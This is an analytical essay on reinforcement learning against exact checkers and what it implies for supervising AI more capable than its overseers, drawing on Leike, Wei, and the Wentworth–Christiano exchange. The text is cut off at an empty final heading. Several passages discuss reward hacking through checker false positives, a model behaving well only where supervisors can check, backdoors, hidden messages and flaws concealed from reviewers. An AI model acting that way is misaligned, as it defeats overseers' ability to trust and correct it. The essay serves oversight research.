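# What training against exact checkers implies for overseeing superhuman systems

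## What an exact checker is and how a model is trained against one

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model attempts a problem, a program checks the attempt, and the training procedure makes passing attempts more likely. Developers use it mainly for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check by program. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly released models, named the method, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made it popular. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a second neural network instead of a program. People compare pairs of answers, the network learns to predict which they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. DeepSeek's researchers kept such networks out of their reasoning training because they had seen models learn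 to exploit them.

The checking program is usually far simpler than the model it helps to train, and it could not write the proof or the code that it accepts. People studying how humans might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves have taken an interest in this, but they disagree about what it implies.

### Three exact checkers

The generator is the model that produces an answer, proof, program or plan. The verifier is the program, person or other model that accepts, rejects or scores that output. An exact checker is a verifier program that decides whether the output meets a fixed, fully specified condition.

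Lean, a language in which mathematicians write proofs for a computer to check, is the clearest example of an exact checker. A small program called the kernel confirms that each step of a proof follows from the rules. A test suite checks code by running it on a list of inputs and comparing the results with the required outputs. DeepSeek's researchers scored answers to competition programming problems this way. The simplest checker is a stored answer key. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Tulu 3 team used a script to extract the last number in the model's response and compare it with the number on file.

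A checker is exact only with respect to its own condition, which may not capture the intended task, meaning what the people who set up the training want done. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, point out that the Lean kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. If someone mistranslated the original problem into Lean, a flawless proof of the wrong statement will pass. Similarly, a suite of ten tests checks a program's behavior on only those ten inputs, and an answer key checks only the final answer, not the reasoning that led to it.

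A checker can err in two ways. A false positive is an output that the checker accepts even though it fails the intended task. For example, one answer checker in the survey accepted numbers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or larger. A false negative is an output that the checker rejects even though it fulfils the intended task. This happens when the key holds "1/2", the model writes "0.5", and the script compares the two as strings. In mathematics, the errors of answer-matching scripts are mostly false negatives. At least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of the correct answers.

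Whether an output is a false positive depends on the intended task. If a checker rewards a correct number reached by invalid steps, that is a false positive when the task was to reason soundly, but not when the task was only to find the number. Reward hacking is gaining reward through false positives instead of doing the intended task.

### One step of training

DeepSeek's researchers combined their checkers with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and most open reasoning models are now trained with that combination. A single training step works as follows.

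The procedure takes a problem and samples several answers from the model, with enough randomness that they differ. Suppose it samples eight. The checker then gives each answer a reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and suppose two pass. Next comes the advantage, a number for how much better or worse each answer did than the group as a whole:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

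The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failing answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero.

Last, the procedure changes the model's weights to make the text of each passing answer more probable and the text of each failing answer less probable, in proportion to the advantages. A cap limits how far one update can move any probability. The procedure then repeats with new problems and new samples from the updated model. Every part of an answer gets the same advantage, so if a passing solution began with a false start that the model later corrected, the false start also gets +1.73.

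If only one of the eight answers had passed, it would have had an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. If seven had passed, the one failure would have had −2.65. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that training mostly reinforces the rare successes on problems the model usually fails, and mostly punishes the rare failures on problems it usually solves. If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, which is why the French company Mistral discarded such groups when training its family of reasoning models (*Magistral*, 2025). *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives a general rule that the size of the update scales with the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model solves the problem. That factor is 0.5 when half the answers pass and about 0.1 when one in a hundred does.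 The checker can only sort answers the model has already produced and never shows it a solution.

Over many steps the procedure pursues an objective with two terms:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

The first term is the expected reward, the average over problems x and over answers y that the model samples. With rewards of 0 and 1, it is the share of answers that pass. The second term penalizes drift from the base model, which is the model before this round of reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities over answers have moved from the base model's, and β sets how heavily that movement counts. The base model may already have had other fine-tuning. Tulu 3, for example, applied RLVR to models that had already been through preference training.

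*Beyond Normalization* (2026) gives the exact solution to this trade-off. The ideal trained model's probability for each answer is the base model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the base model passes 25% of the time, the ideal model passes about 48% of the time with β = 1, about 71% with β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% with β = 0.1. Real training only approximates this, and GRPO, which uses standardized rewards, has a somewhat different solution. But Mroueh proves a similar result for an idealized GRPO: if the base model has some chance of passing, the pass rate settles above its starting value.

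The ideal model multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so if one of the two passing answers in the worked example was a false positive, it gets the same boost as the sound one. Gupta and Joshi also point out that Mroueh's proof holds for any pass-or-fail reward, so GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

*Sparsity Curse* (2026) notes that the drift penalty is common, but Mistral's team removed it entirely. One reason to keep it is that when the Tulu 3 team lowered β, the models drifted further and their average scores across a range of evaluations typically fell.

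### Finding an answer and checking one

The class of problems called NP partly explains why such a simple program can judge work it could not do. These are yes-or-no questions where, whenever the answer is yes, some extra information, called a witness, lets a program confirm it quickly. "Quickly" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

Someone looking for a divisor of 8,051 between 2 and 90 without a hint has to start trying numbers. Someone given the witness, 83, needs only one division to confirm that it goes exactly 97 times. For numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a fast way to find such a divisor on an ordinary computer, but the division is still easy. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are harder to solve than to check, but nobody has proved it. Membership in NP guarantees a short witness only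 when the answer is yes. There may be no short witness for "no such divisor exists" or "this puzzle has no solution", and many claims that something is absent have this form.

Of the three checkers, only the proof checker fits the picture neatly, because the generator supplies the proof as a witness and the kernel confirms it. Passing ten tests doesn't show that a program works on every input. With an answer key, the extra information comes from whoever solved the problem beforehand, not from the generator. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* describes keys and test cases as front-loaded work that makes later checking easy. That seems right, but it means that a key moves the work of solving to an earlier date. This matters a good deal for superhuman systems, because a proof checker can accept a proof of something nobody had proved before, while an answer key can't exist for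 a problem nobody has solved.

The generator–verifier gap is the difference in effort between producing an answer and checking it. Wei's examples show that it varies by task and can reverse. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Proposing a novel diet takes seconds, but finding out whether it benefits people takes years.

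The phrase "generation–verification gap" can also refer to a measurement, as it does in *Weaver*. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen had the language model Llama 3.3 70B answer each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, 100 times. At least one answer was correct for 82.8% of the questions, but choosing the most frequent answer got only 45.5% right. The gap is the difference of 37.3 percentage points, which represents the questions that the model answered correctly at least once but for which its most frequent answer was wrong.

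I would not rely on that figure, because GPQA is multiple choice, and a hundred guesses among four options will nearly always include the right one. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, got only 30.7% by majority vote, not far above chance, yet its hundred answers included the correct one for 95.2% of questions, more than the larger model's did. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the larger model's gap was 16.3 points, between 98.6% and 82.3%, which is probably a better guide to how much accuracy is lost in selecting an answer.

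The two meanings of "the gap" have opposite implications for oversight. A large gap in effort helps a supervisor, because checking the work is much easier than doing it. A large measured gap is a problem, because it means the verifier is missing correct answers that are available. Anyone who says that "the gap" makes oversight feasible or hopeless should specify which one they mean.

### What makes a verifier weak

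A weak verifier is one that could not produce the output it judges. It may lack computing power, knowledge or accuracy. The Lean kernel can quickly check a proof that took an enormous search to find, so it is weak in computing power. A test suite is weak in knowledge because it contains some inputs and outputs but no method for getting the outputs from the inputs. The verifiers in the Weaver project, which were models that scored answers to GPQA questions, were weak in accuracy. Individually, they judged correctly only 43% to 62% of the time.

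An exact checker is weak only in computing power and knowledge, and it makes no mistakes about the condition it checks. It may still make many mistakes about the intended task, which is where false positives come from. A person reviewing a research plan from a more capable system could easily lack computing power, knowledge and accurate judgment. RLVR is therefore direct evidence about supervisors that are slow or ignorant but never wrong about the condition they check, and much less direct evidence about supervisors who misjudge.

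Pooling the verdicts of several inaccurate verifiers can reduce errors. When 20 or more of the Weaver verifiers agreed, their joint verdict was right 91% of the time. But pooling works best when the verifiers err independently, and one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that nine leading AI judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

### Tasks without an exact checker

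Scalable oversight methods are meant to let supervisors judge work that they could not do or fully check unaided. In debate, one proposed method, two models argue about an answer and a person has to judge only a single disputed point. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, explains the need for such methods in *Alignment is not solved*. Much of today's safety work depends on researchers still being able to read and understand what models produce. Once they no longer can, he expects the work to resemble improving a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust.

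How much help a supervisor needs depends on the task. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones, a distinction it credits to Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear success criteria on which experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no such criteria.

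Fuzzy tasks are not necessarily hard to supervise. Nobody can write down precisely what makes a picture contain a bus, but people judge this well, so their judgements can train a model. Bowkis and colleagues reserve "hard to supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without good evidence, so collecting more judgements from the same physicists would not have corrected the error.

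Where no exact checker exists, developers often use a learned judge, which is a model trained or prompted to score outputs. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) list healthcare and large-scale engineering among the fields where evaluation is expensive and relies on people's opinions or on other models. Much of what people would want from a highly capable system lies in fields like these.

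People disagree about what the success of training against exact checkers implies for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. One view takes it as evidence that weak verifiers can train strong generators, since checkers that could solve none of the problems have helped produce models that can. A second view is that it shows only that precisely defined tasks can be checked, and that the tasks that are difficult to oversee are the ones nobody can define precisely. A third view is that even exact checkers can be exploited, because training finds outputs that pass the check without doing the intended task, and that supervisors with less precise standards should expect worse.

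## The view that weak verifiers can train strong generators

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it, so people can train AI systems on tasks they could not do themselves. He wrote this two years before *Tulu 3* gave RLVR its name, and he meant the claim to cover most kinds of work, not just mathematics and code. The success of models trained against exact checkers has since made the claim look stronger.

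### Judging work without being able to do it

Leike drew his examples from five fields. In formal problems, the asymmetry is between solving and checking, as in the definition of NP, and he adds that it also holds in practice, for instance in proof search. Competitive games could hardly exist without it. StarCraft spectators who would lose to any professional can still tell who is ahead from the players' units and economies. People who could never build a smartphone can say which of two they prefer, even on vague qualities such as how nice it is to hold. Employers spend far less time assessing work than their staff spend doing it. Leike reasons that if those assessments were worthless, companies that skipped them would be outcompeting the rest.

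In most of these examples, though, the evaluator gets to see the results. The spectator watches the match, the buyer tries the phone, and the employer finds out whether the project worked. Leike offers nutritional supplements as a counterexample. Buyers would need laboratory equipment to judge them, so low-quality products often flood the market. A supervisor who has to approve a plan before anyone carries it out is in much the same position as these buyers.

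His last field, academic research, is the closest to the work he wants AI systems to do. The machine learning conference NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers, and the committees agreed on whether to accept or reject them 77% of the time. Leike estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews together take about 12 hours. He calls the agreement "incredibly high" for so little effort.

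The raw figure makes the reviewers look more consistent than they were, because a conference rejects most papers and two committees will often agree on a rejection by chance. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, both would accept 6.25% of them (0.25 × 0.25) and both would reject 56.25% (0.75 × 0.75), so they would agree 62.5% of the time. The real committees got about 39% of the way from there to perfect agreement. At the same acceptance rate, if the disagreements split evenly, a paper that one committee accepted had only a 54% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 25% under random selection.

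Leike also compared the 77% favorably with the 70% to 80% agreement among people labelling model outputs for OpenAI. But if those people were choosing between two answers, they would agree half the time by chance. Agreement of 75% would then be halfway from chance to perfect, which is better than the committees did.

A second figure, 94% agreement on accepting papers rated for an oral or spotlight presentation, is harder to interpret. It could mean that one committee accepted nearly all the papers the other rated that highly, in which case reviewers reliably recognize the best work. But it could also mean only that the committees agreed on which papers belonged in that group. That would be much less impressive, since two committees that each picked 5% of papers at random would agree 90.5% of the time.

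Reviewers detect something real with roughly 1% of the effort that the research took, but their verdicts would make a noisy training signal. Agreement between two committees doesn't show that they are right, because they can share a mistaken standard. Leike claims only that evaluation is easier than generation for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

### From easy judgements to hard ones

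Leike applies this principle to supervision mainly through recursive reward modeling. People first train a model on something they can judge unaided, such as whether a reported bug in a program is really a bug. That model then helps them judge whole programs, which they couldn't do alone, and they use these assisted judgments as the reward for training a stronger programming model. The next assistant can help them judge something even harder.

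In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) described these stages as levels. Level one contains the tasks that people can evaluate reliably alone. Level two contains those they can evaluate with an assistant trained only on level one, and so on. If criticizing work is easier than producing it, an assistant about as capable as the generator should be enough at each level. He had some evidence for the first step, since people found 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques.

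He also told his audience how this could fail. Supervisors are soon unable to evaluate the assistant either, and it is hard to know when to trust it. A model might also learn to recognize which tasks its supervisors can check and behave well only on those.

In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a 2023 interview, Filan raised the further problem that if people can't tell good critiques from ones that merely sound good, they may train an assistant to write the second kind, and each round would then make the error worse. Leike agreed that this was a key question and proposed to measure it, for example by deliberately training a deceptive model and seeing whether assisted supervisors catch it.

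Another test compares how often a model can detect a planted flaw with how often it mentions that flaw when asked for a critique. Leike reported in 2022 that the difference was surprisingly small, which suggested that models were reporting most of what they noticed. But the difference did not shrink as the models got larger, which he found worrying.

Leike doesn't expect the recursion to work indefinitely. He thinks it only has to go far enough to supervise a large amount of alignment research, which AI systems would then carry forward.

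### Where evaluation is the harder job

The same essay lists exceptions to the principle. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a given scribble is your signature. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very difficult to tell whether a given file is an encrypted picture of a dog.

Those cases are harmless, but two others affect oversight directly. The first is work designed to mislead the person checking it. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will find nothing wrong in the training code. The second is code that the reviewer can't run because it might contain an attack. Leike concedes that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a well-hidden flaw in it.

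A model may also be right but unable to show why. For example, it might write a program that relies on some large number being prime, supported only by a reliable hunch. Leike would reject the program. The supervisor then loses good work along with bad and may have to use slower code, but she doesn't have to decide whether the hunch was sound.

This is probably the best reply available to an optimist, because it doesn't require supervisors to be able to evaluate everything. They can reject a lot of good work to avoid approving bad work. But they still have to recognize when evidence is missing, and in the backdoor case the evidence would look complete.

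### Leike's later experiments

Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported three experiments from his time at OpenAI, with mixed results. In the first, a small model learned a task from correct labels and then labelled new examples, and a larger model trained on those imperfect labels. The supervisor here is weak because its labels are sometimes wrong, unlike those of an exact checker. The larger model did better than its supervisor on a range of standard language tasks, but hardly improved on it at predicting which answers people prefer, the task Leike cared about most. He took this as some evidence that ordinary human feedback will not scale, but noted that the argument is only an analogy, since small models are not people.

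For the second experiment, his team trained a critic to find bugs in code. It missed far fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT did, but it had been trained on bugs of the same kind. In a harder test, people who could not run the code judged it more accurately on average with the critic's help, but the difference was small enough to be noise.

The third experiment used school mathematics problems. One model tried to convince a small verifier of correct solutions, another tried to slip incorrect solutions past it, and the verifier learned to tell them apart. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution got faster and more accurate at judging the solutions. When the team instead trained a model only to get correct answers, people got worse at judging its solutions. This counts against the hope that training against exact checkers will help human supervisors, because an answer key can grade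 a solution just as well when people can't read it. The models that wrote the more readable solutions also solved considerably fewer problems than they could have otherwise.

By January 2026 Leike, now at Anthropic, was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been, even though his team had made little progress on this problem. In *Alignment is not solved* he writes that they spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks. His best guess at why they didn't get far is that the fuzzy tasks for which they had labels don't benefit from reasoning, so their techniques had little to add. He was optimistic because simple interventions had worked well to correct misbehavior in current models, whose outputs people can still read, and because his field had found ways to measure progress in several areas of alignment research.

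### Verifier's law

Wei bases his argument on training. His "verifier's law", from 2025, holds that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it, in direct proportion. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Verifiability, for him, has five parts:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
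3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The verdicts follow the quality of the solutions closely, with little noise.
5. It is easy to rank solutions by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

A task that meets these conditions allows many training updates, each carrying a lot of information. As evidence, Wei points to benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. Virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past decade met the first four conditions, and AI has solved most of them. But he also observes that a benchmark that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular. The sample therefore consists of tasks people picked because they were easy to check, and it can't show how well training would work on other tasks.

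A supervisor who has to judge research plans from a system more capable than she is could use a learned judge instead of reading every plan herself. This would give her speed, volume and graded scores, which meet the second, third and fifth conditions. The first can't be met if the task is fuzzy, by definition. The fourth is doubtful, given how often specialists disagree about finished papers. She can get more verdicts by using more computing power, but that doesn't make them right.

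Wei expects AI to become much better at verifiable tasks than at others, a pattern he calls a "jagged edge of intelligence". On its own, his law implies that the work most in need of oversight will be the hardest to train for. It supports optimism about supervision only when combined with either Leike's recursion or the claim that training on checkable tasks will generalize to the rest.

### The record in mathematics and code

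The earliest support for this view came from games. When Leike was asked about chess in his 2023 talk, he replied that anyone can see who won without understanding the strategy, and that training on the result with reinforcement learning works.

DeepSeek did something similar with language models. R1-Zero, one of the models in its January 2025 report, was trained with rewards from answer keys and test suites, without first being trained on worked examples of reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, its share of correct answers rose from about 16% to over 70% during training. However, a score based on an answer key doesn't show how much of the reasoning was sound.

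Google DeepMind used a stricter checker, the Lean kernel, to train AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean and learned from which of its attempts passed. In July 2024 the company announced that AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. A companion system solved a fourth, bringing the total to a silver-medal score. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the kernel can't check whether a translation matches the original problem.

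A checker can also guide a search for the answer to a single problem. Wei gives the example of Google's AlphaEvolve, which generates candidate solutions and tests them with a program. It has worked on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. The result doesn't need to generalize, because the aim is only to solve that one problem.

By September 2026 AI systems were writing Lean routinely. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, remarked that Anthropic had just put the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean and that hardly anyone had noticed. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so this was more translation than discovery. The blog also said that authors had begun using a Lean check to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others could follow.

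On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He released a four-page note and a very large Lean file, but no human-readable proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he credited Claude with the crucial steps. He also said that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his description of them "might make zero sense".

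The next day the groups that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and that the groups ran several independent proof checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. The groups also worked from an inert export of the file, so that malicious code in the original could not interfere. Separate checkers help because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

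None of these programs could check whether the theorem at the top of the file was really the Riemann hypothesis. Fortunately, Mathlib already contained a definition that reviewers could compare it with. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that they confirmed that Alpöge's statement matched that definition exactly and that the main theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. The reviewers had to understand a definition and a short list of assumptions, while machines could check the 17 million lines. This is a very good example, for optimists, of a weak verifier judging strong work.

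Human understanding has lagged behind. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version of about 76,000 lines, and two outside mathematicians, Michael Rubinstein and Andrew Sutherland, checked the new work by computer with favorable results. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein's draft explanation for human readers ran to 265 pages and was still incomplete. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, Claude wrote all the code in the shorter version, and its documentation included a warning that no mathematician had read it through. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

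It is also unclear what part checkers played in making Claude capable of this. Alpöge and Claude checked the argument in Lean before releasing it, but International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that his announcement did not say which version of Claude they had used. Nor did it say how Anthropic had trained that version. The proof is therefore strong evidence that a simple program can certify work far beyond its own abilities. AlphaProof and R1-Zero are better evidence that such a program can be used to train a system to do the work, although their results were much more modest.

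### The argument in premises

The results in mathematics and code are relevant mostly to the second premise of the optimistic argument, and only for verifiers that make no mistakes about the condition they check.

1. On many tasks that matter, including tasks without an exact checker, judging an output is easier than producing it.
2. A verifier that could not produce good outputs can still train a generator to produce them, because it only has to tell better attempts from worse ones.
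3. What the verifier accepts stays close to the intended task, even when training pushes hard for acceptance.
4. This training makes the generator more capable, and does more than bring out what the base model could already do.
5. Where no exact checker exists, supervisors can break the judgement into parts that they or their assistants can check, or they can count on ability and good conduct carrying over from tasks that have one.
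6. These methods reach far enough to cover the research needed to make still more capable systems safe.

If all six hold, people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, at least until those systems can help to find something better.

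## The view that the successes show only that precisely defined tasks can be checked

The optimistic argument assumes that judging an output is easier than producing it on many tasks that matter, including tasks without an exact checker. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, disputed this in a 2022 post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks the intuition often comes from thinking about NP. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so even if those problems are harder to solve than to check, that doesn't show the same is true of tasks where checking is hard.

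A problem's membership in NP doesn't show that it is harder to solve than to check, because NP also includes problems that are easy to solve, such as whether a list contains the same number twice. The conjecture that P differs from NP is only that some problems in NP have no fast solution. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) separates this formal conjecture from the looser idea that everything easy to check might be easy to compute. A proof of the conjecture would not help anyone decide whether a research plan is easier to judge than to write.

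### Programs that halt and numbers with two prime factors

Wentworth's counterexample concerns whether a program halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. Writing a program that halts is easy, since one that prints a word and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. Running a program settles the question only if it stops. One that is still running after a year might stop the next day or never.

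As several commenters pointed out, the comparison is lopsided, because the generator picks one program while the verifier has to handle every possible program. For the tasks to match, the generator would have to produce all the programs that halt, which is also impossible. Trivial programs are also easy to check, since a program with no loops or recursive calls always halts. The example shows that a supervisor can't check everything she might receive, but it doesn't rule out her getting a halting program that she can check.

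A commenter suggested a better example, the semiprimes, which are numbers with exactly two prime factors. Multiplying two primes produces one, as in 13 × 17 = 221. Recovering the factors from the product is the slow part, as it was with 8,051. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes, whose product is practically impossible to factor. Nobody knows a fast way to recognize a semiprime of that size without being given its factors.

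If the generator supplies the two factors as a witness, the verifier can simply multiply them and run a fast test that each is prime. The generator already had the factors, so supplying them takes almost no extra work. The same number can therefore be nearly impossible or very easy to check, depending on what comes with it, and a supervisor can make more work checkable by rejecting anything submitted without a witness.

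Prime factors are a good witness that a number is a semiprime because false ones can't pass the check. If two numbers are prime and multiply to the given number, it is a semiprime, whatever the generator's objective. Most explanations don't have this property. *rethinking verifiability* points out that a model's written reasoning contains information about how it reached its answer, and that verifiers trained on such reasoning are usually good enough to help pick the best of several answers. But convincing reasoning can still end in a wrong answer.

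Another commenter made a more formal objection to Wentworth's claim. P and NP are classes of decision problems, and a decision problem doesn't specify what kind of proof to use. Suppose an algorithm A finds a proof whenever one exists and otherwise reports that none exists. Now define a new proof system in which the "proof" is blank and checking it means running A. So for a fixed decision problem, one can always define a proof system in which checking is no harder than generating was in the old one.

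This is correct, but it doesn't help a weak verifier much. She would have to run the generator's algorithm, which she may not have the computing power to do, and know that it never makes a mistake. The argument also requires a valid proof system, and nobody has one for deciding whether a research plan is wise.

### The exchange with Christiano

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, replied to Wentworth that most people's intuition that checking work is easier than producing it comes from everyday experience. Reviewing a paper, for example, is easier than writing one. Investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. People can tell that software is useful to them more easily than they could write it.

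He thought that the halting example was really about borderline cases. It is easy to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall, because you can make it twelve inches tall. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means. But nobody has to judge that pile, because they can ask for a taller one. Similarly, if someone asks for a program that halts and receives one that stops only if it finds a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, she can send it back.

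Wentworth answered that the problem extends beyond borderline cases. A verifier that must work for any input must also work for inputs an adversary has designed to fool it. An adversary would look for outputs that fool the supervisor as well as her checking procedure, and she won't send back an output that looks fine to her. He also argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. He expects that almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review if missing a problem carried a death sentence.

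Christiano replied that if including an error carried a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He thinks people can delegate work to AI systems as long as they have a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

Whether that is enough depends on what happens when they miss something. Suppose a generator plants ten flaws and a reviewer has an independent 50% chance of catching each one. The reviewer has a 99.9% chance of catching at least one, which is enough if a single discovery exposes the generator, the situation Christiano's standard suits. But the reviewer has only a 0.1% chance of catching all ten, which is far too low if a single missed flaw causes a disaster, the situation Wentworth's standard suits.

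They agreed that verifying that arbitrary software is secure is harder than writing secure software. Christiano thought this was almost entirely because an attacker can hide one flaw anywhere, so the defender has to examine everything. His solution is to have AI systems do the searching. Finding a vulnerability may take enormous effort, but confirming it is usually easy once someone has pointed it out. Debate between models relies on the same asymmetry. Christiano said a much more interesting counterexample would be a program whose vulnerability is really hard to confirm even after someone has identified it.

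### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

Another participant asked how this would ever make a system safe. An AI system reports a flaw, people confirm and fix it, and the AI system reports another. When the reports stop, there may be no flaws left, or the AI system may have missed some or chosen not to report them.

The claim "there is a flaw" is true if at least one place in the program contains a flaw, so pointing to that place is enough to confirm it. "There is no flaw" is true only if every place is free of flaws, which no single place can show. One commenter compared the question of whether a plan is free of hidden messages to problems in the class co-NP, where "no" answers are guaranteed to have short proofs. Here "no" means that the plan contains a message, which can be proved by showing the message, but showing someone the plan doesn't prove that it contains none. The same commenter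 thought that deciding whether a series of actions is the first half of a plan to take over the world might be harder still, since the answer depends on what could follow.

Some claims that a flaw is absent have proofs that a program can check. A programmer can prove in Lean that a piece of code never divides by zero, and Lean's kernel can check the proof. But this requires an exact definition of the flaw, and the proof rules out only flaws that fit the definition.

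Wentworth also argued that if there were flaws people couldn't recognize even when someone pointed them out, people would mostly not know about them, so Christiano's lack of counterexamples is very weak evidence that such flaws are rare. As indirect evidence that they exist, he cited the unreliability of juries, which suggests that jurors sometimes can't follow a lawyer who has correctly identified a fault in the other side's case. Another commenter replied that jurors might instead misunderstand the criteria for a verdict, or ignore them.

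Before leaving the discussion, Christiano replied that people could look for less extreme cases. They can check whether some flaws take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and whether some require a lot of expertise. In software, experiments can also settle the matter, because someone who can't explain a vulnerability convincingly can still use it to break in. He had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code. Laypeople could recognize these tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

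I think Christiano has the stronger argument about software. If flaws that nobody can confirm were common, flaws that are merely very slow to confirm should be common too, and people would know about some of them. The contest is limited evidence, though, because its judges could reward only the tricks they understood. And while someone can confirm a software flaw by using it to break in, the only comparable test of a bad research plan may be to carry it out.

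Even so, people may miss flaws that they could quickly confirm. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake that nobody had been trying to hide.

### Tasks chosen because they could be checked

In the same exchange, Wentworth argued that people's experience of delegation is biased toward tasks that are easy to check, because they tend to outsource work when they can tell whether it has been done well. The bias is even stronger in RLVR, which can't run without a checker. Wei considers the asymmetry between solving and checking one of the most important ideas in AI now that reinforcement learning works in a general sense. For anyone who shares Wentworth's doubts, the same observation is a reason to worry that the evidence comes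 only from tasks that can be checked.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of tasks, that 100 of them have exact checkers, and that RLVR works on 90 of those. The success rate on the tasks people have tried is 90%. The overall rate could be anywhere from 9%, if comparable training would fail on all 900 kinds without exact checkers, to 99%, if it would succeed on all of them. We can't determine from the 90 successes alone where in that range the rate falls. We would need some further reason to think that the other 900 kinds are similar.

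The successes are still evidence despite this selection. Developers chose these tasks because they could check them, not because they knew that training would work. A program that returns only "pass" or "fail" might have given too little information to improve a model at difficult mathematics, but it gave enough. This supports the optimists' second premise, that a verifier can train a generator to do things the verifier can't do itself. The selection argument is a good reason not to extend that result to fuzzy tasks without further evidence.

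Another reply is that people can often redesign a task to make it checkable. A commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of websites that let users submit text. It is hard to verify that HTML, the language of web pages, is harmless, so most sites accept only a simpler notation such as Markdown. Supervisors could similarly require an AI system to write programs in a restricted style that makes certain harms impossible. They would lose any useful work that didn't fit the restrictions and would have to know in advance which harms to rule out.

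### Saying what is wanted

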